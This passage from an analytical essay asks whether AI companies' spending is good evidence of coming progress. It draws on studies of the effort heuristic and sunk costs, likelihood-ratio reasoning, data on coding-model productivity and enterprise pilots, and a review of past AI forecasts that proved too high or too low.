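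METR's result doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress for a while, especially if compute is also growing quickly. The result, which came after Naam wrote, does count against the view that AI's help has little effect on the overall pace.

The effect of more research effort also depends on whether AI labour can substitute for experiments. If a training experiment takes ten days to run, an AI that writes the code in an hour instead of a day shortens the whole cycle by less than a tenth. But an AI that could predict the result might make the experiment unnecessary. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis suggested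 that the two were substitutes. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that adding more of either would help little without more of the other.

METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. AI companies could measure this effect by randomly assigning newer or older models to research teams with equal compute and comparing the improvements they find. Naam's case would be stronger if each new point of capability kept adding 9% or less to research productivity, and Cotra's if the gain rose past 15% and stayed there as new ideas got harder to find.

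Companies could also publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI use, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most informative period would be one when research compute grew slowly while models kept improving. If algorithmic progress still sped up, AI labour would be the likely cause. If it slowed, much of the present acceleration probably came from the extra compute.

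## Why people take spending for progress, and when it is good evidence

AI companies publish few figures on how productive their research is, but their spending makes headlines every quarter. According to the argument's third premise, observers take those headlines as evidence of progress and expect a doubled budget to roughly double the results. Psychologists have studied similar mistakes for decades, using poems, theatre tickets and student theses rather than AI.

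### Effort as a sign of quality

In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues tested whether people judge a thing's quality by the effort put into it. They gave everyone the same poem, but told half the readers that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and the other half 18 hours. According to Big Think, the second group rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money. The encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic* describes a second experiment, with two paintings. One group heard that the first painting had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other group heard the reverse. People tended to favour whichever painting they believed had taken longer, so the difference couldn't come from one painting being better.

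The evidence has since weakened. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, describes a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues to repeat the findings. The painting result replicated. The poem result failed to replicate in one sample, and a revised version gave mixed results. The results may differ because people judging two paintings can compare the hours spent on each, while people reading a single poem have nothing to compare 18 hours with. If so, the effect may be stronger when people see rival companies' budgets side by side.

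Effort can also lower people's ratings of a piece of work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had undergraduates rate twenty everyday, non-professional drawings under high- and low-effort conditions. They report an "effort-derogation effect", the opposite of what Kruger found.

None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, so applying them to AI is an inference. A direct test would give forecasters the same record of a company's test scores, randomly vary the budget they read about, and ask them to predict next year's score. Forecasters could reasonably predict a higher score for the bigger budget, because money does buy some improvement, but it would be a mistake to expect much more improvement than past increases in spending had bought.

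### Sunk costs and optimistic plans

Two other well-known errors affect the people who run a project more than the people who watch it. The first concerns sunk costs, which are money that can't be recovered. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just started selling a better one. In that situation, 85% said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. In another group, told of no such earlier spending, only 17% would spend $1 million on such a plane.

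Arkes and Blumer found a milder effect with real money. They randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. People who had paid the full $15 went to an average of 4.1 plays in the first half of the season, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. There was no clear difference in the second half.

The second error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average prediction was 49 days.

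The planning fallacy gives little direct support to the third premise, because Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. An outsider could still adopt a company's underestimate by repeating its timetable. If executives keep funding a programme because of sunk costs (the money they have already spent on it), their spending is weaker evidence of what they expect from it.

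### How strong a signal spending is

Spending can be evidence of progress, because the people who approve it know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI kept its loss figures private until November 2026, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An executive who has seen a new method work in twenty small experiments has a good reason to pay for a large run, and that spending may be the first sign of the method that outsiders see.

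Spending also costs companies more than talk, since they can mention productivity for free but have to pay for a data centre. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis went through 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and found a surge in AI productivity only in what the executives said.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the spending is if large gains are coming than if they are not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

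likelihood ratio = P(spending, if large gains are coming) / P(spending, if they are not)

Multiplying the odds that someone gave to large gains beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give afterwards. Suppose an observer starts with a 40% chance of large gains next year, which is odds of 2 to 3. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| Why companies spend | Chance of the spending if large gains are coming | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Observer's new estimate |
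|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly because of promising private results | 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% |
| Partly for fear of falling behind rivals | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 50% |
| They would spend either way | 95% | 95% | 1 | 40% |

The calculation doesn't include the amount of money, so a modest sum can be strong evidence of coming gains if only a company with good results would spend it. Money that companies would have spent anyway is no evidence of coming gains, even if it adds up to a trillion dollars.

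Spending is weaker evidence of progress when companies are competing, because a company that stops spending while others continue may lose its existing customers. It is also weaker evidence when success would be extremely valuable. If success would be worth $2 trillion, a 10% chance of it is worth $200 billion, so a company might reasonably spend $100 billion on a plan that it expects to fail.

When investors copy one another, many of them may provide no more evidence than a few. Suppose each of five investors studies a company independently, and each reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. One favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and five together have a ratio of about 69, which would raise the observer's estimate from 40% to 98%. If four of the investors simply copied the first, the ratio is still 7/3 and the estimate rises only to 61%. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer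 and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that once the first few people have made the same choice, later ones can be right to follow them and ignore what they know themselves, in which case their choices add no information.

Companies also build data centres to serve existing customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the data-centre boom to both current and expected demand for AI services. Strong current demand shows that people want today's models, but it doesn't show whether next year's will be much better.

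Spending is therefore most informative when fear, fashion and existing demand don't explain it. If one developer suddenly moves half its research compute to a method that its rivals ignore, it has probably seen something they haven't. An outsider can learn much less from a rise in the whole industry's budget.

### Two laboratories with equal scores

Suppose two laboratories, Frugal and Lavish, have best models with the same score, but Lavish spent ten times as much to reach it. Someone who judges by effort would expect Lavish to lead next year, while someone who admires efficiency would choose Frugal.

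A simple model shows what each of them is assuming. Suppose the score depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Frugal has 1 unit of compute and methods ten times as efficient, so both laboratories have 10 units of effective compute. If no other methods improve, next year could go in four ways:

| What changes | Frugal | Lavish |
|---|---|---|
| Neither budgets nor methods | 10 | 10 |
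| Frugal gets ten times the compute | 100 | 10 |
| Lavish learns Frugal's methods | 10 | 100 |
| Both of these | 100 | 100 |

Frugal leads if it gets more money before Lavish learns its methods, but that is hard to do. If Frugal's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months. Lavish might learn the methods from a published paper or by hiring a few of Frugal's researchers. With nothing else known, Lavish is slightly more likely to lead, provided that it spent its money on chips it can use again.

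Other facts could easily reverse that judgement:

- If Lavish spent most of its money on renting chips for runs that are now over, it has no lasting advantage in compute. It may still have learned from its failed experiments which ideas to avoid.
- If Lavish trained its model a year earlier, better methods available to everyone would explain roughly a threefold difference in cost. Frugal would then be less exceptional than it looks, and Lavish may have a newer model almost ready.
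- If Frugal trained its model on the answers of Lavish's model, its low cost depends partly on Lavish's spending. It could catch up cheaply this way but would find it harder to pull ahead.
- If Frugal's methods help more at larger scale, as the transformer did, a bigger budget would benefit it more than the table suggests.
- If both models score 98% on a test with a maximum of 100%, the equal scores may hide a large gap in capability. If one laboratory published the best of fifty versions and the other its only version, luck may have made them look equal.

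The Claude models that advanced the frontier with at most a fifth of Grok 4's training compute offer a partial real-life comparison. The models with better methods did better, though they also had the advantage of coming later. Someone who knew only the two budgets and the two scores could not have predicted this result.

### Whether a better model gets more work done

Even a real gain in capability may bring little practical value. The most direct test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, when a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

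Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within seven days. To remove changes that affected everyone, Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The users also opened pull requests at about the same rate without it, with 5.0 a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release and 5.2 after access returned.

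That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because merge rates had little room to rise. Before the release, developers in the Fable 5 group got 92.7% of their pull requests merged. A model that halved the unmerged share would add about 3.7 points, which is inside the confidence interval. The developers also used Fable 5 for only 27% of their pull requests after it came back. For a pull request that used it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval reaching +8.0, so the data are consistent even with a model that gets every pull request merged.

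The estimate from five ordinary upgrades is more precise. The merge rate of 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. These developers chose when to switch, so selection bias could affect this comparison more than the one based on the suspension. Their weekly merged pull requests rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch, but the interval (−4.9% to +10.2%) includes zero.

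A merge is also a poor measure of value. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, usually without anyone else's approval. A better model could save an hour of work or produce cleaner code without changing whether its user accepts the result. Hua cites another study in which each year of model progress cut the time needed for set tasks by about 8%.

Hua's explanation is that people mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. After the upgrades, developers didn't seem to ask for anything harder, judging by the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features. If this is right, much of the value of a better model comes only when users change what they ask it to do, which may take far longer than 19 days or a week.

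### What users choose and pay for

Usage data also suggest that a higher score attracts less extra use than it used to. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* made this case in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in model intelligence went with 20% more developer traffic, compared with nearly 69% in late 2025. If these rates compound, a 30-point lead used to go with 4.8 times the traffic and now goes with 1.7 times. EconoTimes cautions that this is a correlation and that it measures traffic, not the number of users.

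Price probably explains part of the change. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tested the idea that market leaders eventually offer more performance than ordinary customers will pay for. It analysed about six weeks of data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to some 400 models. About 80% of the volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more.

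But token volume understates what customers pay for the best models. Suppose the cheap models cost an average of 25 cents per million tokens and the expensive ones $5. Out of every 100 million input tokens, the 80 million cheap ones would bring in $20 and the 3.3 million expensive ones $16.50. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical. Carollo and colleagues note that services like it serve heavy, sophisticated users and show large gains for open models, but fewer than 6% of companies in a broader set of business data use the platforms associated with those models.

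Developers still seem to value newer models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most AI traffic in data from Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, runs on models less than two months old. The two findings are consistent if many developers switch to new models that are cheaper or faster and only some pay for the most capable one.

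Revenue is the clearest sign that AI is worth something to its users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes AI companies' revenue as rising at historically fast rates, alongside record compute costs. It also estimates that by early 2026, American consumers were getting $172 billion more value per year from generative AI than they paid for, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Revenue misses much of the tools' value because most of them are free or nearly free.

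The wider economy shows much less. Carollo and colleagues found that AI use is growing rapidly, but most American firms use it very little or not at all. Its effect on overall productivity seems small so far, and they think the recent rise in productivity has older causes. The *AI100* report, which a panel of experts writes every five years for a Stanford study, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. The panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*) and found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

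The panel still thought AI was improving. In its findings, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), it calls the pace of development unprecedented and says AI is already transforming mathematics and software development. AI can improve before the spending on it pays off because companies pay for data centres years before they have finished using them. Suppose a $100 billion data centre earns $10 billion after running costs in its first year and twice as much each year after that. It has earned only $70 billion after three years, but $150 billion after four. If its earnings instead stay at $10 billion a year and its chips wear out after six years, it never pays for itself. Its first-year earnings are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether it will pay for itself.

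Economists disagree about how large AI's economic gains will be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports the view that very large gains for the whole economy are hard to derive from what current models do. It contrasts this with the view of Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects potentially massive gains in productivity. Both views are compatible with small effects so far.

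### Company pilots as trial runs

Companies do their own trial runs of AI in small pilot projects. The best-known figure on these pilots came in 2025 from NANDA, an MIT project that works on infrastructure for AI agents. According to Quartz's summary, 95% of enterprises had got no return on their AI investment, and only 5% had successfully deployed tools at scale.

The method could not support such a precise claim. NANDA's researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. They counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that reported no such effect might have had a small return, an unmeasured return or none.

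The 95% also included companies that had never run a pilot. For tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had tried a pilot and 5% had succeeded, which is one in four of those that tried a pilot. For general chatbots, 50% had tried a pilot and 40% had put them into use, which is four out of five of those that tried. The headline figure excluded chatbots, the AI tools that companies used most.

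Pilots can be worth the money even if most of them fail. If a company runs twenty pilots at $100,000 each and one of them saves it $5 million, 95% of the pilots failed and the company still gained $3 million. But the company has to know which pilot worked. Suppose all twenty tools are useless and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is then 64%, so a company that expands the winner without testing it again may be paying for a useless tool.

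Experiments that randomly give some workers access to AI are better evidence than executives' impressions. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues reported on three of them, with almost 5,000 software developers in total, in *Management Science*. Developers with an early AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though with a wide margin of error. The return was far from zero, even with tools much weaker than those of 2026. But the experiments measured the benefit of having AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much more a company gains when next year's model costs ten times as much to train.

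## What past AI forecasts got wrong, in both directions

Many forecasts about AI promised too much, including some by the field's leading scientists. But in recent years most forecasters have expected too little, and few of the famous failed forecasts had much to do with spending. The record therefore only partly supports the argument's fourth premise, that people who judged AI by the effort behind it have expected too much.

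### Forecasts that promised too much

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the field's best-known failed forecast when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Machines were still nowhere near that ability in 1985, the later of the two possible deadlines.

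Simon's confidence came from early successes. Programs could already prove simple theorems, and some of his colleagues believed that explaining great chess playing would explain the core of human thought. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, and it could only play chess. Neither forecast appears to have been based on spending.

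Japan's Fifth Generation project is more relevant to the argument about spending. In 1982 the Japanese government announced a ten-year programme to build a computer that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), would think, talk and respond to voice commands. Its planners chose logic programming, in which people give a computer facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions. In response to the announcement, American companies formed a research consortium and the US Defense Department started its own programme, though Japan had no results to show yet.

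Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The machine Japan showed in 1989 did not talk, and the project's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected. They had promised 1,000 processors working in parallel and had reached 64. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes a later model with 512 processors. When the programme ended in 1992, the government offered its software free to anyone. The computer industry had meanwhile moved in another direction, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The project trained many engineers and advanced parallel computing, but it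 did not produce a thinking machine.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five or ten years, as Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) recalls. Computers had recently become much better at recognising images, and reading scans looked like a similar task.

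Ten years later, radiologists are in great demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but that is weak evidence because technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results. The salaries show that his advice on training was wrong. They are weaker evidence of how well AI reads scans, because a program can match a doctor at one part of the job while plenty of other work remains.

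Developing driverless cars cost far more than the Fifth Generation project. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Neither happened. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that companies had spent about $100 billion on the technology by 2022, when driverless taxis served only parts of a few cities. The forecasts relied on impressive demonstrations, but a car can drive itself well on ordinary roads years before anyone can trust it with the rare situations that cause accidents.

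The companies that promised driverless cars by 2021 were wrong about the date, but anyone who concluded in 2022 that the $100 billion had bought nothing was also wrong. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The technology still has limits, and California barred the cars from freeways that month after several had entered a construction closure.

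### Whether the famous failures are a fair sample

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was that such AI was 15 to 25 years away, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Fifteen of the predicted dates had already passed, and those failed predictions showed the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions might well suffer from the same errors.

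Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, but that finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record who was an expert. Both agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers working on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data were sparse, but the groups did seem to differ, although most still tended to predict a date about two decades away.

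A collection of past predictions can't show whether people tend to expect human-level AI too soon. Until such AI exists, the only predictions that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 1990 has already failed, while a prediction of 2200 can't be judged yet. Every prediction known to be wrong is therefore too optimistic, even if most people were too pessimistic.

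The most quoted forecasts also make early researchers look more optimistic than they were. Simon's sentence about machines doing any work comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, especially those that involve rough and unpredictable surroundings. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

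People remember bold forecasts, which are a biased sample for the same reason as the best of many training runs: they are selected for being extreme. Suppose 100 experts predict when AI will reach some milestone, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of five years. The earliest prediction will be about 12 years too early, and it is the one likely to make headlines. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, optimistic people are also more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

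The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, five had been settled, and only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one by Hinton. This record is a good reason to distrust loud predictions, but it doesn't measure how accurate ordinary forecasters are.

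### Forecasts that expected too little

Surveys and tournaments are fairer tests, because the organisers choose the questions beforehand and keep all the answers. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 of them answered. The blogger Scott Alexander scored their median answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, and only one outcome fell outside the experts' range.

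Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts did badly. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander scored the answers, all earlier than the median expert expected. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

That tally exaggerates the bias. At least three of the nine milestones, including winning at top-level poker, had already been reached when the experts answered. None of the predicted dates was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The experts' failure to foresee ChatGPT is harder to excuse, because ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

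Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, the forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, they expected 13% and thought more than 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

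In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The superforecasters again underestimated AI test scores, although the AI experts did reasonably well. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but Google DeepMind's Gemini reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

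Both groups even underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. About five years before that date, GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly twice the top of that range, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate. A reader who checked the details reported that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. Planned Obsolescence called these forecasts far too low and predicted a billion-dollar run by 2025, but that prediction was probably too high.

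The fairest single test is a survey of forecasts for 2025, because every question had the same deadline and the answers were scored after it. Epoch AI helped score the answers of 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so if enthusiasm inflates forecasts, theirs should have been too high.

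| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
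| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which some people may not have taken into account. The forecasters' largest error in dollars was on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, but many forecasters also underestimated growth. They said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold.

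Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scores his own forecasts alongside other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of his forecasting panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

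Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what low scores imply. Under the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's index, going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The same improvement from 10% leads to about 18%, but someone who just adds two points would expect 12%.

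AI advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt, who bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a top journal, had conceded by August 2026.

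Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, which biased his review toward finding forecasts too low, the opposite of the bias in a collection of failed predictions. He could already count a forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't count one as too high until the year ended. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out to be too high. But the difference between 32% and 94% is far too large for the timing to explain.

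Some recent forecasts have been too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's creators, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, at which a year's worth of predicted progress takes 16 months. The scenario was still closer than many forecasts that had seemed more cautious.

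### Predictions that deep learning had hit a wall

Some people forecast that diminishing returns would hold AI back. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He recalls in *CONFIRMED* (Marcus) that his main claim was that making models bigger would not fix their false statements or their weakness at abstraction. A year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, up from 44% for GPT-3. GPT-4 was much more capable but still made false statements, so Marcus's claim about those flaws holds up better than any forecast that models would stop improving.

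In November 2024 several news organisations reported that gains from larger models were disappointing. The Information wrote that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model had fallen short of expectations. Marcus took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns, and told TIME, "Now it seems like we are stuck." By Gwern's distinction, the reports mattered only if Orion had done worse than the known curves predicted, because those curves already included diminishing returns.

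The reports were partly right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. It improved on GPT-4o by less than the reasoning models did, and those cost less to pretrain. The forecast of a plateau across the whole field proved wrong within weeks. OpenAI previewed o3 in December, and the Epoch index has since risen more than twice as fast as before.

The forecast of a plateau left out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, even though OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first model to rely on them, in September 2024. TIME mentioned the model as another possible route to progress. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the magazine that each tenfold increase in scale required new innovations, but that this did not mean AI progress would slow overall. His view has held up much better than the claim that AI was stuck.

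Marcus also predicted that price wars would keep revenue low, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Todd. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but about a year later AI was solving major open problems.

CSET was more careful, projecting a 90% pass rate for programs written by a trillion-dollar model. On its curve, cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes a thousand times as much money. The curve may have been right about what happens if developers only add compute. But nobody improves AI by adding compute alone, so it was a poor forecast of pass rates. People had already pushed them above 90% by using existing models in inventive ways.

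CSET also saw early signs that compute growth for the largest models was slowing. Epoch AI's later data are consistent with steady growth since 2020, so that warning was premature.

### What forecasters reasoned from

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts based on spending, so the fourth premise has mostly not been tested directly. Simon and Hinton based their forecasts on recent successes, and the car companies based theirs on demonstrations. The American reaction to the Fifth Generation project is the clearest case of people overrating a budget. CSET also used budgets, but its forecast was too low. Forecasts based on spending can err in either direction, depending on what the forecaster assumes the money will buy.

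Muehlhauser describes a collection that includes only three published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. Armstrong and Sotala object that such reasoning works only if AI needs no new ideas. They distinguish grind, which is steady work with fairly predictable results, from insight, whose timing is unpredictable. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In 2012 they doubted a solution was close, but Alpöge's proof came 14 years later, so insight can come sooner than expected as well as later.

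Forecasters who extended past measurements have often done well over a year or two. Epoch AI thinks people in the 2025 survey underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they judged the test to be hard instead of following its trend. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path in their 2025 model. But they had originally published a faster curve that contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted.

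Extrapolation fails when the trend changes. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. That conclusion was right, but anyone who extended the paper's curve would have missed the jump to 50% about a year and a half later. Revenue forecasters made the same mistake when they assumed that revenue would keep growing by a factor of two or three each year.

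Expert impressions look least reliable, because they can depend on how a question is worded. In the 2016 survey, Grace asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Alexander found that the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. He suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years", whatever year it is.

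*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) likewise concluded from case studies that models beat expert judgement. The evidence suggests that extrapolating from past measurements works better, but doesn't prove it, because the forecasts compared here came from different people, years and questions. A proper test would give forecasters the same questions and randomly assign each to see a company's budget, its past scores or neither.

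### Test scores and real-world use

Many observers believe that AI beats expectations on tests and disappoints in practice. The best statistical support comes from *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which analysed 69 settled questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards too much or too little progress. But forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference.

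Those other measures are weak evidence of whether people find AI useful. One was based on a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Another, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, were only slightly too high, and the error could have been chance. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

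Later forecasting errors don't divide neatly between tests and use. In the 2025 survey, people underestimated revenue by about half and overestimated public concern. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue and predicted that its valuation would rise earlier than it did. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Yet AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. Outsiders can underestimate the industry's revenue in the same year that a company falls short of its own plans.

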